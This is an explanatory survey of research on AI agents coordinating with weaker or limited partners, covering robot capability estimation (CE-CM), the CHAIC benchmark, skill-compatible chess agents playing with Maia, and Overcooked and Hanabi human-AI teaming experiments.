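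### From behaviour to abilities

Tisnikar and colleagues therefore estimate the partner's abilities directly, using a method called Capability Estimation via Contextual Models, or CE-CM. It represents the partner as a capability vector, a list of yes-or-no entries such as "can pick things up in the kitchen". The robot assumes that these entries stay the same across tasks.

In the robot's model, an action that requires a missing ability changes nothing. If the person cannot lift heavy boxes, "pick up the box" leaves the box where it is, so a planner searching for an efficient plan will avoid that action. The model keeps the action in the person's action space because it may work elsewhere. For example, someone may be able to pick up a bowl in the kitchen but not in the study.

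After each task, the robot knows the goal and the sequence of states that the two agents went through. It then does the following:

1. It samples many possible capability vectors. In the household experiment it draws 500, and each ability has an 80% chance of being present.
2. For each vector, it computes a joint plan for the task it has just observed and simulates the result.
3. It compares the simulated sequence with the real one. The household version describes each state as a set of facts, such as "the bowl is in the kitchen", and measures how much the two sequences differ on a scale from 0 to 1.
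4. It keeps the vector if the difference is small enough, below 0.24 in the household experiment.
5. It adds the vectors it kept to those from earlier tasks. If more than half of the vectors in this pool include an ability, the robot concludes that the partner has it.
6. It uses this estimate to make a joint plan for the next task, but carries out only its own part.

This is a form of approximate Bayesian computation, which tests whether a simulation can reproduce an observation instead of calculating the observation's probability. An exact calculation would need the probability of the observed behaviour under every possible vector of abilities. Twenty abilities give more than a million vectors, each of which requires its own plan.

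### An example with two abilities

Suppose a robot wants to know whether a person can lift heavy boxes and whether they can climb stairs. The first task is to move a heavy box and a lamp from the van to the ground floor. The robot assumes a penalty of 1 for each object the person carries and 4 for each object it carries itself. The person carries the lamp, and the robot ends up carrying the box.

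| Possible abilities | Expected samples out of 500 | Cheapest joint plan | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can lift and climb | 320 | Person carries both objects | No |
| Can lift, cannot climb | 80 | Person carries both objects | No |
| Cannot lift, can climb | 80 | Robot carries the box, person the lamp | Yes |
| Can do neither | 20 | Robot carries the box, person the lamp | Yes |

None of the 100 samples that the robot keeps includes lifting, so it concludes that the person cannot lift heavy boxes. Climbing appears in 80 of them, which matches the 80% probability the robot started with, because the task had no stairs and so provided no evidence about climbing.

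The conclusion about lifting depends on the assumed costs. If the person could lift the box but disliked it so much that the true cost was 6, the lowest-cost plan would give the box to the robot however strong the person was. A robot that still assumed a cost of 1 would mistake this dislike for inability. CE-CM can account for a sensible division of work, because its planner considers who is nearer and who can do the job at lower cost. It can account for preferences only if the designer has included them in the costs, and anything else that keeps the person away from the box will look like inability.

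A single task can also leave it unclear which ability is missing. Suppose the robot had instead seen itself carry a heavy box upstairs. It would reject only the samples in which the person can both lift and climb, and keep the other 180. The person can lift in 80 of these and climb in another 80, or 44% each. Both are below half, so the robot would conclude that the person can do neither, even though the person lacks only one ability in 160 of the 180 samples. The robot loses this information because it decides on each ability separately.

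The pooling in step 5 can also weaken earlier evidence. Suppose that after the ground-floor job, there is only a lamp to carry. All 500 new samples predict that the person will carry it, so the robot keeps them all, and 400 of them include lifting. If repeated samples count separately, 400 of the 600 samples in the pool now include lifting. The robot would now conclude that the person can lift heavy boxes, without having seen another heavy box. An exact Bayesian calculation would multiply the likelihoods from the two tasks and keep the first conclusion.

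Pooling lets the robot drop an old conclusion when the partner's limits change. When a simulated partner switched to a different set of limits after five tasks, the error in the robot's estimate eventually fell to about 0.1.

### Results in a simulated household

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested CE-CM in a simulated flat with five rooms, where a robot and a simulated person cleaned and put away a plate, a bowl, a toothbrush and a blanket. There were 20 possible abilities, covering four actions in each room: moving there, picking things up, putting them down and washing them. The robot had all 20. One simulated person could go anywhere but could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room.

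The researchers did 20 runs of five tasks each. By the fifth task, the robot's estimates of both partners' abilities had almost no errors. A robot that credited its partner only with abilities it had already seen the partner use learned more slowly, and one that always assumed its partner had full ability never improved.

The simulated person could correct the robot when its next action conflicted with the person's own plan. At first the person corrected about 75% of actions. This fell below 5% for the more limited partner and below 30% for the more capable one. In some of the remaining corrections, both plans gave the action to the same agent but at different times. The more limited partner may have been easier to predict because fewer plans were possible.

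### Many good ways to make a salad

The method did less well in a version of Overcooked with 10 abilities. The researchers combined three kitchen layouts with three recipes to make nine tasks, had the robot learn from five, and tested it on the other four. One simulated partner could not handle vegetables, another could not cut or deliver, and a third could not handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, between 18% and 20% of the entries in the robot's estimate were still wrong.

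The robot gave its partner far fewer impossible jobs, including in the four tasks it had not learned from. But the partners corrected it almost as often as before, except the one who could not handle plates or deliver, who corrected it modestly less often. Several plans in this game are about equally good, so even a robot that knows exactly what its partner can do may not know which plan the partner will follow.

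People vary even more than simulated partners. Fifteen people each played 15 recorded games (225 in total) under the same three sets of limits, with an assistant that did not adapt to them. Everyone used the same strategy on some tasks, but strategies differed widely on harder ones. CE-CM usually kept fewer than 10 samples per task because, even with the right vector, its single simulated plan rarely resembled what a person had done.

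The researchers therefore developed CE-CM-Div, which simulates up to 50 different plans for each vector and keeps the vector if any of them is close to the real game. This version kept between 120 and 175 samples over five tasks and made fewer errors:

| Limits imposed on the person | Entries wrong, CE-CM | Entries wrong, CE-CM-Div |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Cannot cut or deliver | 75% | 39% |
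| Cannot handle plates or deliver | 46% | 27% |

This is a large improvement on CE-CM, but it is still not very accurate. Both the people who could not handle vegetables and those who could not handle plates or deliver lacked three of the ten abilities. A robot that assumed they could do everything would have had 30% of the entries wrong, about the same as CE-CM-Div. A looser comparison avoids rejecting the right vector, but it probably also accepts more wrong ones.

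### Partners who don't correct the robot

CE-CM assumes that the partner knows what both agents can do and will step in whenever the robot departs from the best joint plan. The observed behaviour then reflects the partner's plan. To make this possible in the experiment with people, the screen showed each player what they could not do and what the assistant was about to do, and players could override it.

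Someone at home with a new robot has no such screen. They may have to learn the robot's limits first, and they may misjudge their own, for instance while recovering from an injury. They may also see the robot do something unhelpful and let it continue because interrupting isn't worth the trouble.

If the person doesn't correct the robot, it could keep underestimating what the person can do. Suppose the robot picks up a heavy box and the person, who could have carried it more easily, lets it. CE-CM treats this as the person's choice and infers that the person cannot lift heavy boxes. The robot then plans to carry every heavy box itself, and if the person keeps letting it, each job seems to confirm the mistake. The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because a box that the robot wrongly leaves for the person stays in the van. Tisnikar and colleagues allowed corrections in all their experiments,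 so they did not measure how often a lack of correction would lead to lasting mistakes.

An agent would have less to infer if its partners came with descriptions of their skills. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested such an arrangement, with OpenAI's GPT-5 managing simulated teams of people and AI systems. When GPT-5 assigned every task at the start from the workers' skill descriptions, it averaged 0.50 out of 1 for reaching the project's goals. When it reasoned step by step and made changes along the way, it averaged 0.31 but kept to the project's rules more often. Masters and colleagues still list as an open problem how to infer new teammates' capabilities and reliability from limited interaction.

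### Watching two robots carry one object

A partner's limits are especially hard to see when two robots carry the same object, because one can make up for what the other cannot do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this compensation as evidence of the partner's limits. In its simulations, a helper watches one robot carry an object with a partner that has hidden limits, such as a joint that can turn only part of the way. The helper then replaces the first robot on a new task, where obstacles block the direct route.

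For each possible limit, the method calculates how likely both robots' actions would be if the partner had that limit. It assumes that each robot usually chooses good actions, given what it expects of the other, but sometimes chooses worse ones. When the first robot makes an unusual move that makes sense only if its partner has a stiff joint, the estimated probability of a stiff joint rises. The method multiplies the likelihoods from all the demonstrations, so a demonstration that is equally likely under every limit doesn't change the estimate.

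Ye and colleagues tested this with a rod in two dimensions, a beam held by two robot arms on fixed bases, and a beam held by two arms on moving bases. With the fixed arms, using both robots' actions roughly halved the errors compared with using only the limited robot's. With the rod, the first robot's actions stopped helping once the helper had seen several demonstrations. The success rates on the new tasks, after eight demonstrations, were:

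| What the helper uses | Rod | Fixed arms | Moving arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about limits | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Limits estimated by CE-CM-Div | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Limits estimated by the new method | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| The true limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

A helper that imitated the demonstrations failed every new task.

These tests favoured the new method, because the simulated robots chose their actions by the rule it assumes and the true limit was always on its list of candidates. CE-CM-Div was also at a disadvantage, since Tisnikar and colleagues developed it for household and kitchen abilities. But the helper learns by watching, so the partner does not need to correct it. *Moving Out* (2025) includes experiments with people on similar problems, such as moving heavy items together and getting an item round a corner.

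### Helping partners with physical limits

Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, introduced a test called CHAIC, in which the helper knows much less at the start. It sees a realistic simulated world only through its own camera and has to work out both what its partner wants and what its partner finds difficult. The partner is a program that follows fixed rules and comes in four limited versions:

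- A child 1.2 metres tall can reach things up to 1.5 metres high.
- A person in a wheelchair can reach things between 0.25 and 1.5 metres high, and furniture may block the way.
- A person walking with a bicycle moves slowly, must park before picking anything up, and has a child who may run away.
- A frail person has one sixth of the normal strength.

An action beyond the partner's reach or strength may still succeed, but its chance of success falls exponentially with how far it exceeds the limit. Unlike the simulated person in the household experiment, these partners attempt actions and fail, so the helper can watch for failed attempts.

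The eight tasks involve finding objects and taking them to a goal, such as a truck on moving day. The main measure is the share of wanted objects that the helper and its partner deliver before time runs out. In mid-2024, Du and colleagues compared helpers that acted at random, followed handwritten rules, or used OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4. GPT-4o received recent camera images, while GPT-4 received text from a separate program that identified the partner's actions and whether they had succeeded. An "oracle" helper followed rules similar to the handwritten ones but knew the partner's goal, the identity of every object and the progress of the task.

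| Task | Partner alone | Random | Rules | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 53% | 52% | 64% | 63% | 65% | 77% |
| Child, high objects | 30% | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| Child, high containers | 37% | 36% | 45% | 43% | 49% | 69% |
| Child, high goal | 28% | 33% | 35% | 26% | 36% | 61% |
| Wheelchair, low objects | 51% | 50% | 66% | 69% | 70% | 82% |
| Wheelchair, obstacles | 7% | 21% | 44% | 40% | 42% | 60% |
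| Bicycle, shopping | 37% | 39% | 49% | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| Frail person, moving house | 17% | 48% | 65% | 70% | 69% | 76% |

On average, the partner delivered about 33% of the objects alone, 50% with the rule-following helper and 53% with GPT-4. The rule-following helper did not try to infer anything about its partner, so most of the benefit came from having a second, able-bodied worker. Even the random helper nearly tripled the share of furniture that reached the truck.

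GPT-4 came closest to the oracle in the shopping task, but there its instructions stated that the partner was walking a bicycle, moved slowly and had to stop at a shop to load the basket. Du and colleagues gave the oracle the goal and a perfect view of the objects, but did not list the partner's limits among the things it knew, so its advantage does not measure how much knowing those limits helps. Helpers did have trouble with goals. In the seven tasks where the researchers measured this, 25% to 74% of the objects GPT-4 delivered were ones the partner wanted, compared with 82% to 91% for the oracle.

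The obstacle task comes closest to testing whether a helper responds to what its partner cannot do. The partner's wheelchair cannot get past the furniture between rooms, so a sensible helper would clear the way first. The helpers that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o often left the furniture in place and carried objects to the goal themselves.

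## How should a strong agent play when a weak partner may make the next move?

An agent that knows what its partner does badly can choose actions that leave the partner with easier work. The best action for the team may therefore differ from the one the agent would take alone. Chess is a good place to study this because programs play far better than any person, researchers have records of billions of human games, and an engine can estimate how much each mistake worsens a player's position.

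*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of skill-compatibility between agents with a very large gap in skill. Skill-compatibility is a strong agent's ability to act so that a much weaker partner can continue well from where it leaves off.

### Two chess games for unequal partners

They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level, as the standard for comparison. The weak partner was Maia 1100, a program that imitates weak human players. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, introduced Maia as a version of the game-playing program AlphaZero that learned from human games and aims for the most human-like move instead of the best one. There are nine Maias, for ratings from 1100 to 1900 on the Elo scale, where weak players are rated about 500 and the strongest people about 3000.

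A weakened copy of Leela would have been easier to make but a poor substitute. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that the natural ways of weakening an engine don't make it play like people at a particular skill level. An agent that practised with one might learn to work around mistakes that people don't make.

Both of Hamade's games have two teams, each with a strong player and a Maia, and partners cannot talk. In the coin-flip game, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, so the strong player never knows whether it or Maia will make the team's next move. In the piece-naming game, which chess players call hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with a piece of that type. The strong player can never move a piece itself, so the partners differ in their available actions as well as in skill.

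One team paired a weak player with an adapted agent, and the other paired the same weak player with Leela. A score above 50% for the adapted agent's team means that the adapted agent was the better teammate. It doesn't show synergy, where a team plays better than its strong player would alone, and Leela would almost certainly do better with no partner at all. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, finds that the field has given little attention to whether teams have synergy.

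### When the best piece is the wrong piece

Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move that gives the team an 80% chance of winning, while any other knight move leaves it with 30%. The best rook move gives 60% and other rook moves 40%. Maia usually misses the good knight move but nearly always finds the good rook move.

| Piece named | Chance of winning after the best move | After another move | How often Maia finds the best move | Expected chance of winning |
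|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 80% | 30% | 20% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40% |
| Rook | 60% | 40% | 90% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58% |

A player who looks only for the best move will name the knight and give up 18 percentage points. With these numbers, naming the knight is right only if the partner finds the good knight move more than 56% of the time.

### Three ways to plan for a weak partner

Hamade and colleagues built three agents, called Expector, Tree and Attuned. All three try to maximise the team's expected result when Maia makes some of the moves, but they estimate that result differently.

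Expector looks a short way ahead and averages over what may happen. In the piece-naming game, this is the calculation in the table. If P(m | t) is the probability that Maia plays move m when asked to move a piece of type t, and W(m) is the estimated chance of winning after that move, Expector looks for the type with the highest value of

Σ P(m | t) × W(m),

where the sum runs over all legal moves with that type of piece. In the coin-flip game, it chooses its own move but averages over the coin flips that follow and over the moves Maia is likely to make.

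Tree searches many possible continuations of the game, as Leela does. An ordinary engine's search concentrates on strong moves for both sides, but Tree's also allows for weak players' moves, so it maximises the expected result of a game in which Maia keeps taking part. Tree can therefore avoid a line of play that becomes difficult for its partner only several moves later.

Attuned learns by playing many games of the variant with Maia as its partner. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to better results, to raise the expected final score. A new kind of partner would require new training games, whereas Expector and Tree use an explicit partner model that a designer could replace.

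All three come close to a best response to a partner whose habits are known. Leela, in contrast, trained by self-play, which prepared it for games in which an equally strong player makes every move.

### Better teammates, worse players

The adapted agents did better than Leela as teammates but lost badly to it in ordinary chess. In the table, a draw counts as half a win. The rating differences come from the standard Elo formula, D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S)), where S is the share of points scored.

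| Agent | Game | Score against Leela's team | Equivalent rating difference | Score against Leela in ordinary chess | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | Coin flip | 66.5% | +119 | About 14% | −315 |
| Tree | Piece naming | About 60% | +70 | About 0.5% | −920 |

For comparison, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) notes that a new version of a major chess engine rarely gains more than 50 points over the previous one. Points from the two games aren't strictly comparable, but planning for the partner clearly made a substantial difference.

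Strength still matters in these games, and matching the weak partner's style is not enough. Hamade and colleagues included a control in which another Maia replaces the strong player, so it matches its partner's style perfectly but has no extra skill. In the coin-flip game, this team is much weaker than Leela and Maia, because Leela still makes half of its team's moves. The adapted agents therefore need both a strong player's judgement of positions and a good idea of what Maia will do in them.

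### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

An agent can win more games while playing worse moves if its moves change the mistakes other players make. Hamade and colleagues distinguished three ways this can happen.

- **Tricking** means leaving the opposing Maia a position in which it is likely to go wrong. The effect appears in the size of that Maia's mistakes when it replies.
- **Helping** means leaving one's own Maia a position it can handle. In the coin-flip game, the effect appears when the team next moves and the coin picks Maia. In the piece-naming game, it appears at once, because Maia chooses a move as soon as it hears the name.
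- **Indirect effects** reach beyond these immediate replies. For example, an agent may steer the whole game toward simpler positions.

The size of a mistake is how much lower the chance of winning is after the move played than after the best move. To find an agent's effect, one compares the weak players' mistakes in its games with their mistakes when Leela plays in its place.

Suppose an adapted agent's own moves in the coin-flip game lose its team 1 percentage point more than Leela's would. If the opposing Maia moves next, its average mistake grows from 6 points to 8. If the agent's own Maia makes the team's next move, its average mistake shrinks from 6 points to 5. Each Maia moves half the time, so on average the team gains 1 point from tricking the opposing Maia and 0.5 from helping its own. After subtracting the point lost on the agent's own move, the team gains a net 0.5 points each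 time the agent moves instead of Leela, even though the agent is the weaker chess player.

In this example, two thirds of the benefit comes from exploiting an opponent. A household robot and its owner have no opponent to trick, so only helping and its indirect effects would carry over to their work. The 66.5% therefore measures how well Expector plays this particular game, and probably overstates how much it helps its partner.

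The mixture also explains why the same agent can do so badly in ordinary chess. A plan that depends on Maia's mistakes half the time works badly against Leela, which makes very few.

### The strong partner's next turn

How far a strong agent should adapt depends on how likely it is to make the next move itself. Suppose it can choose a sharp move or a quiet one. Ignoring the opponent's reply for simplicity, the team's chances of winning depend on who follows up:

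| Move | If the strong partner follows up | If the weak partner follows up | Average with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 75% | 43% | 59% |
| Quiet | 62% | 59% | 60.5% |

The quiet move is slightly better with a fair coin, but the sharp move would be better if the strong partner had more than about a 55% chance of making the next move.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied the case where the strong partner makes one move and the person plays the rest of the game alone. They compared the move recommended by Stockfish, another superhuman engine, with a method called Valuemax. Valuemax picks the move with the highest expected result if a player of the person's rating makes every later move. The gain from stepping in is

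Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected result from position s if the person carries on unaided, and Q(s, a) is the expected result if the program first plays move a. The same formula also tells the program when to step in, since it should save its one move for the position where the gain is largest.

The researchers estimated these values with a model trained on 256 million positions from online games. They then simulated the rest of the game from 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings. For players rated 800, the win rate after Valuemax's move was over 2 percentage points higher than after Stockfish's. At 2400 the advantage was only about 0.3 points, because strong players are better at following up Stockfish's moves.

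When the program could step in repeatedly, the results changed as one would expect from the sharp and quiet moves. At a rating of 800, Valuemax stayed ahead of Stockfish when the program made up to half the moves, but at 2400 it stayed ahead only up to about 5%. Valuemax assumes the person will make all the remaining moves, which becomes less true the more often the program steps in. Expector avoids this error in the coin-flip game because it accounts for its own possible turns as well as Maia's.

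### What happens with real players

Narayanan and colleagues also tested single moves with 20 local chess club players, who played 600 games. The researchers chose 100 positions where their model predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play by at least 20 percentage points. Each game began just after one of the three moves, and the person played on against a program that imitated players of similar strength.

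Below a rating of 2000, people won significantly more often after Valuemax's move than after Stockfish's. The difference was more than 35 points among the weakest players, well above the model's prediction. There was no difference among the strongest players, although the model had predicted a 20-point advantage there too. The model seems to have overestimated how well weak players could follow up Stockfish's moves and underestimated how well strong players could.

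The experiment confirms that an objectively better move can leave real people worse off. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers picked extreme positions. In simulations, the average advantage in ordinary positions was between about 0.3 and 2.5 points, and the researchers estimated that detecting it with people might take tens of thousands of games. Participants also did not have to decide whether to accept a recommendation, because the program had already made the move.

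### How well can an agent know its partner?

Hamade's agents had an unusual advantage because they could use the partner itself, or something very close to it, as their model of the partner. An agent built to work with people has to rely on an imperfect imitation of them. Monroe and colleagues tested several such imitations on about 884,000 positions from online games. The original Maia, set to the level closest to the player's rating, predicted 51.6% of people's moves, while the team's own Maia-3 predicted 57.1%.

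These figures are less discouraging than they look, because Expector needs good estimates of how likely each of its partner's moves is, not a prediction of the exact move. A player of a given rating may reasonably choose any of several moves in the same position. But even a model that is accurate for the average player at that rating can be wrong about an individual.

In the earlier example, an agent that expects its partner to find the good knight move 20% of the time will name the rook. If its actual partner finds the move 80% of the time, the agent has a 58% chance of winning, when naming the knight would have given it 70%. What works with one partner may not work with another, so the agent would need to update its model of the partner during the game. But it gets little evidence that the model is wrong, because when it names the rook, it doesn't see what the partner would have done with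 the knight.

A simulated weak player may also differ from a real one in the information it has. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined Maia-2, a later program that can imitate players at many levels, in positions where it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the program's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every setting, so the information was still there when the program blundered. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

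A human beginner who misses a threat may not have seen it. The cause of the mistake matters a great deal when an agent has to judge whether a hint would help, though not when it only has to predict the next move. A simulated beginner could be misleading about whether a hint would help. Maia 1100 may not have this problem, since it imitates only one level of play, whereas Maia-2 represents strong and weak players in a single network.

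### Letting the weaker partner choose

Naming a piece is a crude way to guide a partner. If the strong agent names the knight, the partner can still choose a terrible knight move but can't choose a good rook move. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible arrangement, in which a program rules out the options it rates badly and a person chooses from the rest.

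Their 1,600 participants played a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile. A program trained on the game scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles whose score came within a set margin of the best. The program also added a small random boost to the other tiles' scores, which made it easier to search for the best margin. Players had almost no choice at a margin of 0 and could choose any burning tile at a margin of 1.

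People did best with a margin of about 0.1, scoring about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the program alone. Unlike most of the experiments on advice, this is a case of synergy in which the AI was the stronger partner. The person could not make a serious mistake by the program's standards but could choose among options that the program rated almost equally.

The gain over the program is small and comes from a single game. It may also look slightly larger than it is, because the researchers compared many margins and reported the best. But the method is more practical than Expector in that it needs no model of how people choose. The researchers only had to try different margins and measure the results.

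People sometimes restrict a partner in a similar way. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players played the piece-naming game with a Maia rated 1500. On each turn, the person decided whether to name the piece or make the move. After the AI lost a knight, one player chose to name pieces to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up". Another called this role "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and predicting what the AI would do with it.

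The study did not test Hamade's agents, but it shows one way a human partner differs from Maia. Given "rook", Maia chooses among the rook moves. Some of Nargund's players took the AI's choice of piece as a clue to its plan, and one wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning" behind it. Expector might name the rook only because it predicts that its partner would misplay the knight. A person could then waste time looking for a brilliant rook move, or reject the obvious good one because it seems too simple.

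## What happens when highly skilled AI agents play cooperative games with people?

Unlike Hamade's chess agents, an agent that plays with the public must guess the habits of strangers, who are also trying to guess what it will do next. Researchers have studied such teams mainly in Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and the battle game Honor of Kings. People and AI agents can take much the same actions in these games, so the results are mostly about differences in skill and habit.

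### Expecting a copy of oneself

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of their five Overcooked kitchens and trained a simple program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to play well with this imitation. Two other agents trained without encountering human play, one by self-play and the other in a group of three AI agents.

In simulation, each agent played with a second imitation of a human player, built from recordings that the researchers had kept separate. The two agents that had trained only with AI did very well with their usual partners, but with this imitation they struggled to match a program that only copied people.

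The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained on human play scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also did significantly better with people than people did with each other. These results exclude games in which people made no effort to cooperate. With those games included, the agent's advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

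The self-play agents had learned to play in one particular way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on everyone going round in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. A planning program that always looked for the best joint plan did badly, partly because it assumed its partner would move as efficiently as it did.

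People learned to work around some of these habits. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was in the way, so people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the differences were smaller with people than in simulation. A team can therefore get a reasonable score even when the person is doing most of the adapting.

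### Practising with beginners

Training with the imitation of human play may instead have helped only because the imitation was erratic, which put the agent in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) found that a good mix of AI partners could prepare an agent better than an imitation of people.

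Their method, called Fictitious Co-Play, starts by training 32 agents separately through self-play. Each agent develops its own habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers save a version of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and when it is fully trained. They then train a new agent to play well with all 96 saved versions. The saved versions no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

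To see how much the less skilled partners mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Agent trained with all skill levels | Agent trained only with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
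| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An untrained partner can contribute very little, so the trained agent must have produced most of the 8.6 soups in the last row. The agent that had practised only with experts seems to have relied on its partner to do a full share of the work. The range of skill among practice partners mattered more than the number of partners. When the researchers started with only 4 self-play agents, each saved at all three levels, the new agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the imitation of people.

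In the experiment, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. They delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a group of AI agents, or alongside a model that imitated human play. Participants also preferred it to all three, although their preference over the agent trained with the human imitation was slight (p = 0.047).

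Part of the reason may be that people rarely moved in these games, which ran at five steps a second. An agent that has practised only with experts has never had to work around someone standing still. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) took a similar approach, training an agent with partners whose habits were deliberately incompatible with each other. In Coordination Ring, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045), with whom they averaged 3.25.

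Carroll's and Strouse's experiments compared teams with other teams, not with an agent cooking alone, so they do not measure synergy. Forced Coordination is the only one of the five kitchens where the partners have clearly different jobs, because one cook can only pass ingredients and dishes, and the other can only cook and serve.

### Good scores with a partner nobody likes

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The score is the sum of the top cards of the piles, so the maximum is 25.

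Hints are scarce, so experienced players give them extra meaning. For example, two players might agree that pointing out a card means "play this now". Agents trained by self-play invent their own conventions, which a new partner could not know. A training method called Other-Play is meant to prevent this. Swapping two colours throughout the game makes no real difference, so Other-Play trains an agent not to rely on arbitrary choices such as giving red a special meaning.

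*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Twenty-nine people each played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt that they and SmartBot understood each other better, and thought it was the better player.

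Some people felt this way even though they had done much better with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their total scores over three games were:

| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner plays in an unfamiliar way. Other-Play also assumes that its partner has trained to play with strangers, whereas human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. Some Other-Play agents still develop private codes, such as using a colour hint to announce that they will discard their fifth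 card.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, which found only a weak link between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent. Each of the 241 participants played with two of eight agents and rated them on trust, predictability, mutual understanding and teamwork. The correlation between score and rating was 0.35, or 0.20 without the agent that chose moves at random, so differences in score accounted for only about 12% of the variation in ratings, or 4% without the random agent. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about it.

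Obvious mistakes seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% were for plays that the agent already had enough information to rule out. Both Other-Play and a related agent made this mistake relatively often. A clever move that looks like a mistake could have the same effect on a person's trust.

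In the later experiment, people also gave some of the highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which showed that they don't object to learned agents as such. Off-belief learning builds up conventions in stages. A level 1 agent takes only the literal meaning of a hint under the rules, for instance that two cards are red. A level 2 agent learns to play with a level 1 partner, and so on. This gives each convention a basis in the rules, which may make it easier for a stranger to follow.

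Neither of these experiments included human partners for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes one that did. Each of the 94 participants played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent, and two with a learned agent. The researchers used the experiment to help develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

Human experts are not always the best partners either. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of people with over 500 hours of Hanabi experience played with a wide range of strangers. The agents waited before moving so that people could not recognise them by their speed. Overall, the agents scored higher than the experts. Each group played only a small number of games, but the agents tended to do better when their partners were less skilled,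 while the experts were clearly better with other experts.

### A standard test with simulated people

Each of these experiments used different participants and agents, so their scores are hard to compare. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore created simulated human partners that any research team can use for testing. They trained these programs to imitate more than 100,000 two-player and about 46,500 three-player games of Hanabi from a website. Programs trained only by imitation made serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers then had them practise with themselves and penalised them for straying from human play.

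Research teams can train their agents with 3,079 of the recorded games but do not get the simulated partners themselves. They register in advance and have one chance to play 1,000 test games online. Three mistakes end a game with a score of zero. When the challenge opened in mid-2025, the average scores were:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
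| Trained with an imitation of people, as in Carroll's experiment | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation followed by practice | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told the conventions | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation of people only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
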